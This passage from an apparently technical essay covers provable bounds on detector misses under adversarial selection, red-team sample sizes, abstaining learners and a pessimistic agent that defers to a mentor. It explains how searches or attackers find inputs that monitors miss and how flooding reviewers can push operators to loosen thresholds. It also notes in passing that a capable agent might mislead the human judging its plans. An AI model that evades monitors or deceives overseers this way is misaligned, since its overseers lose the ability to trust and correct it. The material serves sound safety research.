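It equals zero when the two distributions are the same. Because it is an average, a small KL divergence does not rule out a huge ratio on a few inputs. It still gives a bound on misses, but a much weaker one:

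$$Q(M) \leq \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves the same inequality with logarithms to base 2. The proof is short. Write $m$ for $Q(M)$ and sort all inputs into "missed" and "caught". Lumping inputs together in this way cannot increase the divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \geq m \ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-\varepsilon} \geq m \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \ln 2.$$

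The last step uses the fact that $m \ln m + (1-m)\ln(1-m)$ is never below $-\ln 2$. Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose a detector misses one natural input in a million, and inputs are then selected by best-of-1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which earlier papers had treated as its exact value. For $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 5.91, so the KL bound limits the miss rate on selected inputs to $(5.91 + 0.69)/13.82$, or about 48%. The density-ratio bound limits it to 0.1%. For the KL bound to reach 1% with the same selection, the detector's miss rate on natural inputs would have to be about $10^{-287}$.

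A better proof could not tighten the KL limit much, because some selections come close to it. Suppose an agent's inputs follow the test distribution 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time it seeks out something the detector misses. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the KL divergence is only about 1.06, even though $W$ is about 100,000. The formula allows a miss rate of about 13%, and the true rate is 10%.

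Training with a KL penalty limits $W$ in one idealised case. Such training usually maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. This factor is about 7 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. Real training may not reach the exact solution. A KL limit may also constrain an agent very little in novel situations if the original model only imitates the people it was meant to resemble.

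### What it costs to test

How many test inputs would it take to make a useful promise? Suppose a system searches hard enough that $W$ is 10,000, and its developers want to promise at most 1% misses. They need $\varepsilon$ to be no more than one in a million. A detector with miss rate $\varepsilon$ gets through $n$ independent tests without a miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 95% confidence this has to be 5% or less, so

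$$n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon} = 3{,}000{,}000.$$

A single miss would raise the required number of inputs to about 4.7 million. The inputs also have to be close to independent, so three million consecutive frames from one drive would not be enough.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests of harmful behaviour in AI models. If 299 trials produce no harm, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 1 in 100. A clean result quickly becomes weaker evidence as harms get rarer. If 520 prompts, the number in the benchmark AdvBench, produce no harm, the likelihood ratio between a harm rate of 0.001 and one of 0.0005 is 0.77, which barely favours the lower rate. Kaur finds current benchmarks adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

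Searching for failures can take much less effort than waiting for them. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above. But this calculation requires knowing both success rates, and a campaign that succeeds equally often against both models provides no evidence when it fails.

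Some recent methods estimate the rates of rare failures without millions of trials. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) partly reverse a language model's safety training so that failures become common enough to count, then extrapolate back to the original model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, they estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct measurements. But at $W = 10{,}000$, a rate of one in 100,000 still allows 10% misses, or 30% if the true rate is three times the estimate.

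Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over queries instead. They measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, including queries that produced none in the test. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assume the larger set comes from the same distribution as the test. Selection breaks that assumption, so a developer would still have to multiply by $W$.

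The same is true of a guarantee about failures that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a failure unlike any found so far. This limit stays valid however often the testers look at it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit becomes too optimistic if testers check it after every test and stop at a good moment. The paper also extends the method to cases where the test tasks and the deployment tasks differ in a known way. The shift caused by a search or an opponent is rarely known in advance, but if $W$ is known, a 0.01% chance of an unseen kind of failure under the test distribution becomes at most $W \times 0.01\%$ after selection.

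AUROC, the most common summary of a detector's performance, is little help at this scale. Two detectors, A and B, could both have an AUROC of 0.99. Detector A scores 1% of novel inputs below every familiar input and the rest above every familiar input. Detector B scores all novel inputs above 99% of familiar inputs and below the remaining 1%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, A misses 1% of novel inputs and B misses none. A best-of-1,000 search for misses would almost always find one with A and never with B.

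A very high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate on selected inputs either. If one novel input in a million scores below every familiar input and there are no other errors, the AUROC is 0.999999, which rounds to 1.000. The size of the test set also limits the guarantee. If a detector misses none of 10,000 novel inputs, its miss rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which is enough to guarantee at most 1% misses for $W$ up to about 33.

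### Inputs that the test never produces

All of these bounds fail when selection can reach an input that the test distribution never produces. If $P(x) = 0$ and $Q(x) > 0$, the density ratio and the KL divergence are both infinite. The evidence itself has a gap here, because two detectors can agree on every input the test could contain and disagree on all others. They will get the same score however long the test runs, even if one is useless against the inputs that a search finds.

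Carey gives the corresponding result for agents. If a strategy has any chance of taking an action that never occurs in the trusted distribution, its performance can be arbitrarily bad, because the trusted behaviour contains no information about how bad that action is. When actions vary continuously, each exact action has probability zero under the trusted distribution, so the result applies to any agent that always takes the action it rates best, even if it rates actions partly by how closely they imitate the demonstrations.

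Approximating the trusted distribution can create the same gap. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent can have a small KL divergence from a model that imitates a trusted person, yet an infinite KL divergence from the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the imitation takes it once in a thousand times because of uncertainty about what the person would do. An agent that copies the imitation exactly will also take the action once in a thousand times, and no test on the person's own behaviour would have included that action.

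Inputs that hardly ever occur naturally can be nearly as bad as inputs that never do. An attacker who always submits one exact image $x$ makes it $1/P(x)$ times as likely as it is naturally. If camera noise independently sets each of 100 pixels to one of two equally likely values, $P(x)$ is at most $2^{-100}$, so $W$ is at least $10^{30}$. Treating all images that differ only by noise as one input would lower $W$, but this works only if the detector classifies them all the same way, and tiny changes to pixels are a standard way to fool neural networks.

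Best-of-$n$ sampling and quantilizers avoid the problem because they can only return inputs that the original distribution could have produced. A search that builds an input from scratch, or edits one step by step until the detector accepts it, can also return inputs that the distribution could not have produced.

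## Guarantees for learners that may abstain on arbitrary inputs

Some guarantees hold even for inputs that the test distribution would never produce, so they need no limit on the density ratio. They let the learner abstain, and they usually assume realizability, which means that the correct labels follow some rule in a class that the learner can search.

### Answering only when the surviving rules agree

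KWIK learning, which Taylor and colleagues cited as a precedent for zero mistakes, is the strictest of these frameworks. Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, designed it for learners whose own exploration affects which examples they receive, so inputs may arrive in any order and from any source. For each input, the learner must either give the correct label or answer "I don't know", after which it receives the label. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as a special case of learning with abstention, in which the penalty is infinite for a wrong answer and finite for an abstention. The wiki page *Reliable prediction* lists KWIK as one way to build an AI that predicts human answers only when its predictions are reliable.

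If the class of rules $H$ is finite, a simple algorithm meets the standard. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls it enumeration:

1. Keep every rule in $H$ that fits all the labels received so far.
2. If the remaining rules all give the new input the same label, answer with that label.
3. Otherwise abstain, receive the correct label, and delete the rules that got it wrong.

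The learner never eliminates the correct rule, so its answer is right whenever the remaining rules agree. Each abstention eliminates at least one wrong rule, so the learner abstains at most $|H| - 1$ times. If only "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" remain, one labelled photograph of a Soviet tank under a cloudy sky eliminates the wrong rule.

As the number of rules grows, a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain much more often. Suppose there are 1,000 rules, and rule $a$ labels a number positive if it is at least $a$. If the true threshold is 1,000, an opponent can present the numbers 1 to 999 in order. The remaining rules disagree on each number, and its label eliminates only one of them, so the learner abstains 999 times. A learner that always answered with the majority of the remaining rules would make at most nine mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half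 of them.

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes a relaxation of KWIK that permits a fixed number of mistakes. Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Suppose the learner predicts with the majority when at most 30 rules disagree with it, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention then eliminates at least 31 rules, so there are at most 32 abstentions before a mistake. A mistake leaves at most 30 rules, and the learner can finish by enumeration with at most 29 more abstentions. The bound on total abstentions falls from 999 to 61.

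With infinitely many possible thresholds, the number of abstentions under KWIK has no limit. Enumeration can also require exponential memory. For example, if each rule requires some subset of 100 yes-or-no features, there are about $10^{30}$ rules to store.

Enumeration also requires realizability, meaning that $H$ contains the correct rule. If it doesn't, the surviving rules can agree on a wrong answer. A KWIK learner receives the correct label only when it abstains, so it would never discover the mistake. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) identifies the realizability requirement as a major limitation, since it restricts the standard framework to learners that can represent their environment exactly.

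### Choosing what to reject after seeing the test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtain guarantees for many infinite classes of rules by accepting a small rate of mistakes. They measure a class's richness by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line have $d = 1$, because they can give a single point either label but can't make the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Intervals have $d = 2$, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

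In their framework, PQ learning, the learner receives $n$ labelled examples from a training distribution $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from a test distribution $Q$, which can be anything at all. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it accepts, and it abstains on the rest. If $f$ is the correct rule, the learner succeeds when

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S] \;+\; \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } x \in S] \;\leq\; \varepsilon.$$

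In other words, it must rarely reject inputs like those in training, and it must rarely accept a test input that it gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version with an adversary, in which the order of moves is crucial:

1. The learner fits $h$ to the labelled training examples.
2. Nature draws a test set from $P$. The adversary, who knows $h$, $f$, the data and the learner's code, replaces as many of the test inputs as they like with anything they like.
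3. The learner receives the altered test set, without labels, and only then chooses what to reject.

The adversary can calculate what the learner would reject from any test set, but must choose the test set before the learner decides what to reject.

Suppose an input is positive if it lies in some unknown interval, and all 1,000 training examples are negative. The interval must lie in one of the 1,001 gaps between or beyond the examples, but the learner cannot tell which. If it abstained wherever the rules consistent with the training data disagree, it would abstain on practically every new input. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this can happen even when the test inputs come from the training distribution. If the learner instead committed in advance to labelling some gap negative, and the interval lay in that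 gap, an adversary could put the whole test set inside the interval and make every prediction wrong.

A learner that has seen the test set can reject every gap that contains more than, say, 20 test inputs and label everything else negative. The interval lies in only one gap, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, whatever the adversary does. It also rejects few ordinary inputs, because an ordinary test set of 1,000 inputs has about one in each gap and hardly ever more than 20.

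The algorithm Rejectron extends this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension:

1. Fit a classifier $h$ that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test set, reject every input on which the two differ, and search again.
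4. Stop when no such rival remains.

The correct rule also fits the training data, so it is a possible rival. When the search stops, even the correct rule disagrees with $h$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test set, so $h$ makes mistakes on at most that fraction. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test set, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and a few rounds with rules from a simple class cannot reject a region that contains many ordinary inputs but no training examples.

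The rival that Rejectron needs is the rule that makes the fewest errors on an artificial dataset. In this dataset, each training example appears $n + 1$ times with the label that $h$ gives it, and each accepted test input appears once with the opposite label. An ordinary training procedure can therefore find the rival if it reliably finds the rule with the fewest errors.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of mistakes on the altered test set and the share of rejections on the original one are both at most

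$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n} \log_2 2n} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For intervals, with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this comes to about 7.6%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 830,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rate is $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is worse than the $d/n$ rate of ordinary learning without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than $\sqrt{d/n}$ on every class.

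This limit holds whatever the adversary submits, but it still concerns an average. With 10,000 test inputs, a limit of 7.6% allows about 760 mistakes. A designer can lower the tolerance $\varepsilon$ at the price of more rejections, whose share is then at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2 2n + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Ruling out all mistakes in the test set requires $\varepsilon$ to be below $1/n$, which makes this limit exceed 100%. PQ learning therefore falls short of the zero significant mistakes that Taylor and colleagues wanted.

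### How many inputs the learner may reject

PQ learning limits rejections only for inputs from $P$. The share of inputs rejected under $Q$ can exceed the share under $P$ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the latter case, the learner may reject every input from $Q$. No method can avoid this in general, because if all the training examples are copies of one input, they may reveal nothing about any other.

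The density ratio does help limit false alarms. Among test inputs that are at most $W$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, the learner rejects at most $W$ times the share it rejects under $P$. This applies the earlier bound on misses to rejections.

Rejections can be useful in themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained to read lung scans before 2019. COVID-19 scans might each look normal to it, but a cluster of similar ones would be suspicious. Flagging them could help doctors recognise a new disease, though the hospital would still need somebody to read the flagged scans.

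Kalai and Kanade give each abstention a fixed price $\alpha$, where a mistake costs 1. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst total cost that any of those rules could imply. If an adversary replaces a share $c$ of the test inputs, the average cost is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

$$\alpha c + \frac{2d\log_2 2n + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

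The algorithm thus does about as well as if it had been told which inputs were replaced. For intervals, the second term falls to 1% with about 5,800 labelled examples, compared with 830,000 for the PQ guarantee. The rate improves because the algorithm no longer has to keep rejections under $P$ low as a separate goal. Kalai and Kanade describe the shifted region as an "unknown unknown". The learner doesn't know where this region is, but the correct labels there must still come from a rule that it can consider.

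### Capital letters and a repeated mistake

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters, training classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case letters. They then built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the natural set was capitals. To fill the other half of the adversarial set, they found one image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to one pixel.

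SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in option to reject inputs, had an error rate of 0.81% on the natural shift, the test with capitals, and rejected mostly capitals. This low error rate did not predict its 76.78% error rate on the test with repeated mistakes. SelectiveNet does not use the unlabelled test set to choose what to reject, so it cannot detect that thousands of inputs are nearly the same.

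The alternative was a simple relative of Rejectron that trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then rejects inputs that clearly belong to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few mistakes on either test. However, the attack was easy to spot because it relied on repetition. An attacker who needs only one success could submit a misclassified letter once, and the theorem permits sufficiently rare mistakes.

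### Injected inputs in a stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, which suits systems that must respond immediately and cannot wait for a whole test set. In each round, an adversary either allows a clean input to be drawn from a fixed distribution or injects an input of its choice. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then receives the true label. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The learner is not told which inputs were injected, so it cannot work out how many of its abstentions counted.

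Thresholds show how much the source of the inputs matters. After $n$ random examples, only the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive remains in doubt. The next random input falls in this gap only if, of all $n + 1$ points, it is the closest to the threshold on its side, which has probability at most $2/(n+1)$. A learner that abstains in the gap therefore abstains fewer than 20 times on average in 10,000 rounds.

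An adversary can instead put every input in the middle of the remaining gap. Whatever label the learner predicts, some threshold that fits all the earlier labels makes the prediction wrong. The gap shrinks but never closes, so a learner that has to answer can be wrong in every round.

The Littlestone dimension measures this weakness. It is the depth of the deepest tree of inputs in which each input's label determines the next input and every path of labels fits some rule. It is also the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that cannot abstain. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

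Abstention removes the problem for thresholds. If the learner abstains in the gap and predicts everywhere else, it makes no mistakes, and it abstains on at most about $2\ln T$ clean inputs in $T$ rounds. An adversary can inject many inputs into the gap, but abstentions on those inputs are not penalized.

This rule fails for intervals, because every gap between negative examples stays in doubt until a positive example appears. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner take a small risk and predict negative when the nearest examples on both sides are negative. If the prediction is wrong, the learner has found the interval, so it makes this mistake only once.

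For general classes, Goel and colleagues first assumed that the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. They bounded mistakes by about $d^2 \log T$ and abstentions on clean inputs by about $6d$ on average. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) later corrected inaccuracies in the proofs and extended the result for thresholds to noisy labels.

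Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved these bounds. Let $V$ be the set of rules that the learner still considers, and let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ can label $k$ random clean inputs in every possible way. Their algorithm measures the remaining uncertainty by

$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V),$$

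where $\beta$ sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. For each new input, the algorithm calculates what $\Theta$ would become under either label. If both values exceed three quarters of the present one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake cuts $\Theta$ by at least a quarter. Since $\Theta$ starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

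$$\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

A clean input rarely leaves $\Theta$ large under both labels, so the expected number of clean abstentions is at most $2T/\beta$. When learning intervals over a million rounds, setting $\beta = T$ gives at most 96 mistakes and at most two expected clean abstentions. These bounds hold for any number of injections, even if the adversary adapts to everything so far.

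Knowing the clean distribution turns out to be worth a great deal:

| Clean distribution | Adversary | Mistakes | Expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | order of $d\log T$ | at most 2 |
| Unknown | Fixed in advance | order of $\sqrt{dT}$ | order of $\sqrt{dT}$ |
| Unknown | Adaptive | similar growth with $T$, but only for some classes | similar growth with $T$, but only for some classes |

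For intervals over a million rounds, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 1,400, before constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable when the clean distribution is unknown. In their construction, the adversary prepares many stretches of inputs on which any prediction is risky. Only one stretch, chosen at random, is clean, so the learner cannot tell where its abstentions count against it.

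The proof for adversaries fixed in advance relies on reordering the clean inputs. This doesn't work against an adaptive adversary, who would have injected different inputs if the order had changed. For adaptive adversaries and an unknown distribution, the proof also assumes a limit on how many distinct sets of rules can remain after a few labels. Linear classifiers satisfy this assumption, but with $p$ features the bound on mistakes includes a term of order $p^5(\log T)^5$. For 100 features, $p^5$ alone is ten billion, so the bound is uninformative over a million rounds. It remains open whether a finite VC dimension is enough. The algorithms would also typically take time exponential in $d$.

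### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent's action often changes its next input, whereas a wrong label in these models does not by itself do so. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to an agent that imitates an expert and may stop partway through a task. The agent learns from recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, then acts in a test environment where actions have different effects, as on an icy road. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

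The SeqRejectron algorithm collects all the policies that match the expert's recorded actions. It picks one to follow and a small set of others as validators, and the agent stops as soon as any validator would act differently. A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. If $K$ validators and one challenger are drawn independently from the same pool, the chance that the challenger is strictly the first to disagree with the chosen policy is at most $1/(K+1)$, or 1% for 99 validators. A game-theoretic argument turns this into a guarantee against every policy in the pool, including the expert's own.

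For a finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies, the stopping rate and the excess cost, as a fraction of a task's largest possible cost, both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. Longer tasks do not weaken this guarantee unless they raise the possible cost or require a larger policy class. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would need a number of recordings that grows with the square of the task's length.

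SeqRejectron also needs recordings from the test environment to choose its validators. The recordings need not include actions, but they must show the situations the expert encounters there. Goel, Pei and Wang suggest dashcam footage from a new city. Such recordings are realistic to obtain when competent people already work in the new environment, but much less so for an agent that reaches situations no human expert has handled. The agent's own earlier recordings would not meet the condition. An agent that can consult a mentor while it acts does not need such recordings in advance, though it needs a different kind of guarantee.

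Goel, Pei and Wang tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. It learned from 30 landings without wind and received 30 unlabelled expert landings with wind and a stronger initial push. With a suitable threshold, it often handed over control in the wind and almost never did so without wind. The expert's controller had been tuned for the windy environment, so it could reliably supply test recordings and safely take over.

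Stopping can cause harm, since a lander, for example, cannot pause in mid-air. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore also bound the total cost when the expert takes over as soon as the agent stops. This bound guards against an agent that stops only after making the situation unrecoverable, but it requires an expert who is ready to take control.

### Detecting novelty without assumptions

None of these theorems guarantees that a learner can tell novel inputs from familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues (2021) and Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that no such guarantee is possible without assumptions about the novel inputs.

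For example, suppose there are a million possible inputs, and half are chosen at random to be familiar while the rest are novel. A detector trains on 1,000 of the familiar ones. Of the other 999,000 inputs, 499,000 are familiar and 500,000 are novel, and the training data don't indicate which are which. If the detector flags 30% of the inputs it was not trained on, it will on average catch 30% of the novel ones and raise false alarms on 30% of the familiar ones. Any detector's expected AUROC on these inputs is therefore 0.5, the same as guessing.

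Real detectors do better because familiar inputs usually resemble each other and novel ones usually look different. A benchmark tests whether this pattern holds for the novel inputs it contains. The pattern may not hold for novel inputs that a search or an opponent picks because they look familiar to the detector.

PQ learning avoids the impossibility because it limits mistakes without requiring the learner to recognise novelty. Suppose the million inputs lie along a line and a threshold determines their labels. After 1,000 random training examples, points on only about 0.2% of the line still have uncertain labels. The learner can label almost everything else correctly, including novel inputs, even though it cannot tell which inputs are novel. Ambiguity identification can therefore succeed where novelty detection cannot, provided the correct rule belongs to a sufficiently simple class.

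### What a neural network facing a capable agent may lack

For common neural network designs, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. With $d$ at one million, which is small by current standards, bringing the PQ bound down to 1% takes about 800 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. The networks that training finds may be much simpler than the class as a whole, but the theorem does not account for this.

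Realizability is also hard to establish for a network. If the best available rule is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both training and test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee mistake and rejection rates that are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For an $\eta$ of 1%, that is about 3.5%. Similarly, if the best policy available to SeqRejectron departs from the expert's in 1% of tasks, the bounds on stopping and on excess cost contain a term of order $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%. These results require the rule's error rate to be small on test inputs as well, so a tiny error rate in training gives no protection if the rule is badly wrong on the inputs an opponent would choose.

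The guarantees also assume that the learner can search its whole class for a rule that disagrees with the one it has learned. Each training run of a network produces only one rule, and the rules from several runs may be wrong on the same inputs. If the search misses the correct rule, Rejectron can stop too early and accept inputs that it gets wrong.

A deployed system may also lack the advantage of moving last. An image filter can review the day's uploads in the evening and remove what it should have rejected, but a system that controls a power grid has to decide before it sees the rest of the day's inputs, and it may be unable to undo a mistake. The injection model allows immediate decisions, but its best bounds require a known clean distribution. Nobody knows that distribution exactly for a general-purpose AI agent, and the agent's own actions may keep changing it.

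Correct labels can also be hard to obtain. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate their model with a processor that guesses which branch a program will take, where the correct answer soon becomes clear. A human judging whether an agent's plan is safe may not know the answer, and a capable agent might mislead them. PQ learning needs no labels for its test inputs, but it requires the correct rule to stay the same between training and use.

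In the injection model, a learner is not penalized for abstaining on injected inputs, however many there are. In practice, an attacker could send so many suspicious inputs that the human reviewers fall behind, and the operators might then raise the detector's threshold to keep the system running.

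## Theory of agents whose own actions lead to unfamiliar situations

An agent that learns by copying a person can end up in situations that the person never faced. Suppose it takes a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ per step while it stays in situations that the person also visits. Over a task of $T$ steps, the chance of making any mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. The first mistake may lead somewhere new, where all the remaining actions could be wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is at most $T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$, the chance of making any mistake is at most 0.01, but the upper limit on the expected number of mistakes is 10.

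Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) review this bound in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and observe that in earlier formal work on imitation, the environment restarted after each attempt, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. An agent that can't restart needs to recognise an unfamiliar situation before it does something irreversible there.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A Bayesian learner has a set $\mathcal{M}$ of hypotheses about the world. It gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$, and increases the weights of those that predict its observations well. Its probability for a failure $F$ is the weighted average

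$$P(F) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(F).$$

Suppose a learner gives 90% of its weight to a hypothesis that predicts a bridge will hold a lorry, and 10% to one that predicts the bridge will collapse. The learner then gives a collapse a probability of 10%, and the disagreement between the hypotheses is a reason to ask someone. This uncertainty is a known unknown because it is among hypotheses the learner already holds.

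A failure is an unknown unknown for a learner if it has a substantial probability in the real world but a probability close to zero under every hypothesis to which the learner gives noticeable weight. For example, if a lorry is likely to skid on ice but neither of the learner's two hypotheses accounts for ice, both predict a safe crossing. The learner then correctly calculates from its hypotheses that the probability of failure is $P(F) \approx 0$.

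Taylor and colleagues argue that a Bayesian tank classifier could automatically become uncertain about an American tank in sunshine, but only if it has a variable for how much brightness matters. They describe finding the right variables as quite difficult in practice.

Designers also have unknown unknowns, which may differ from the system's. A system that considers a very large number of hypotheses may include one describing a failure that no designer thought of. The best-known theorem about unknown unknowns relies on this difference.

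### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that maximizes reward but assumes the worst about anything it has not ruled out. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. The agent also has a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent does the following:

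1. It ranks its models of the world by weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$.
2. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the models it kept. It selects the plan for which this worst case is best.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
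4. If the mentor's value exceeds the plan's worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor acts. Otherwise the agent takes the first action of its plan.

Writing $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ for the models it keeps and $V_\nu^\pi$ for the expected reward of plan $\pi$ in world $\nu$, the second step selects

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

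For example, suppose a delivery robot's usual route is worth 0.6 in every model. A shortcut is worth 1.0 in a model with 70% of the weight, 0.8 in one with 27%, and 0 in one with 3%, where the robot falls into a canal. At $\beta = 0.95$ the robot keeps only the first two models and takes the shortcut, because its worst case of 0.8 beats the usual route. At $\beta = 0.98$ it also keeps the canal model, so it takes the usual route.

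Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs a mentor to demonstrate actions it would not try. The mentor acts directly rather than approving the agent's proposals. Cohen and Hutter point out that people who would never stumble into a complicated failure themselves might not recognise one in someone else's plan. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

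Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has not happened yet. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, though the mentor might. Here $\mu$ is the true world, $w(\mu)$ is the weight that the agent gives it at the start, and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is or that it would be bad.

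The proof uses a hypothetical world $\mu_E$, which is identical to the real world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after. Before then, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ among its models. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent either finds a better action or defers.

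The pessimistic agent can handle harmless novelty such as a new date. If it keeps a model in which all reward stops on 1 January 2030, every action has a worst case of zero when that day arrives, so the agent lets the mentor act. The proof assumes that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, so the next reward refutes the model. The agent can then carry on, having deferred to the mentor once for that possibility, as it does for each one like it.

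The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models, the same kind of realizability assumption that limits KWIK learning. The set of models must also include every world-model up to some level of computational complexity, and detecting $E$ must not exceed that level. The result therefore covers failures that the designers cannot describe but the agent's models can, and gives no protection against failures that none of the models can describe.

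It may also require extreme pessimism. If the true world starts with a weight of one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, limiting the risk to 1% means $1-\beta$ can be no more than $10^{-11}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which could raise the true world's weight considerably.

Nobody can run this agent in a complicated world, because it would have to update an enormous set of models and search over all plans in all of them. Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only when the set of models is very simple. The results about performance and deferral also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes.

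An agent that respects precedent can still behave differently from its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads enough more often than tails for a statistical test to distinguish it from the mentor. This is a harmless example of a distribution shift that an agent causes by pursuing reward.

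### Little constraint in novel situations

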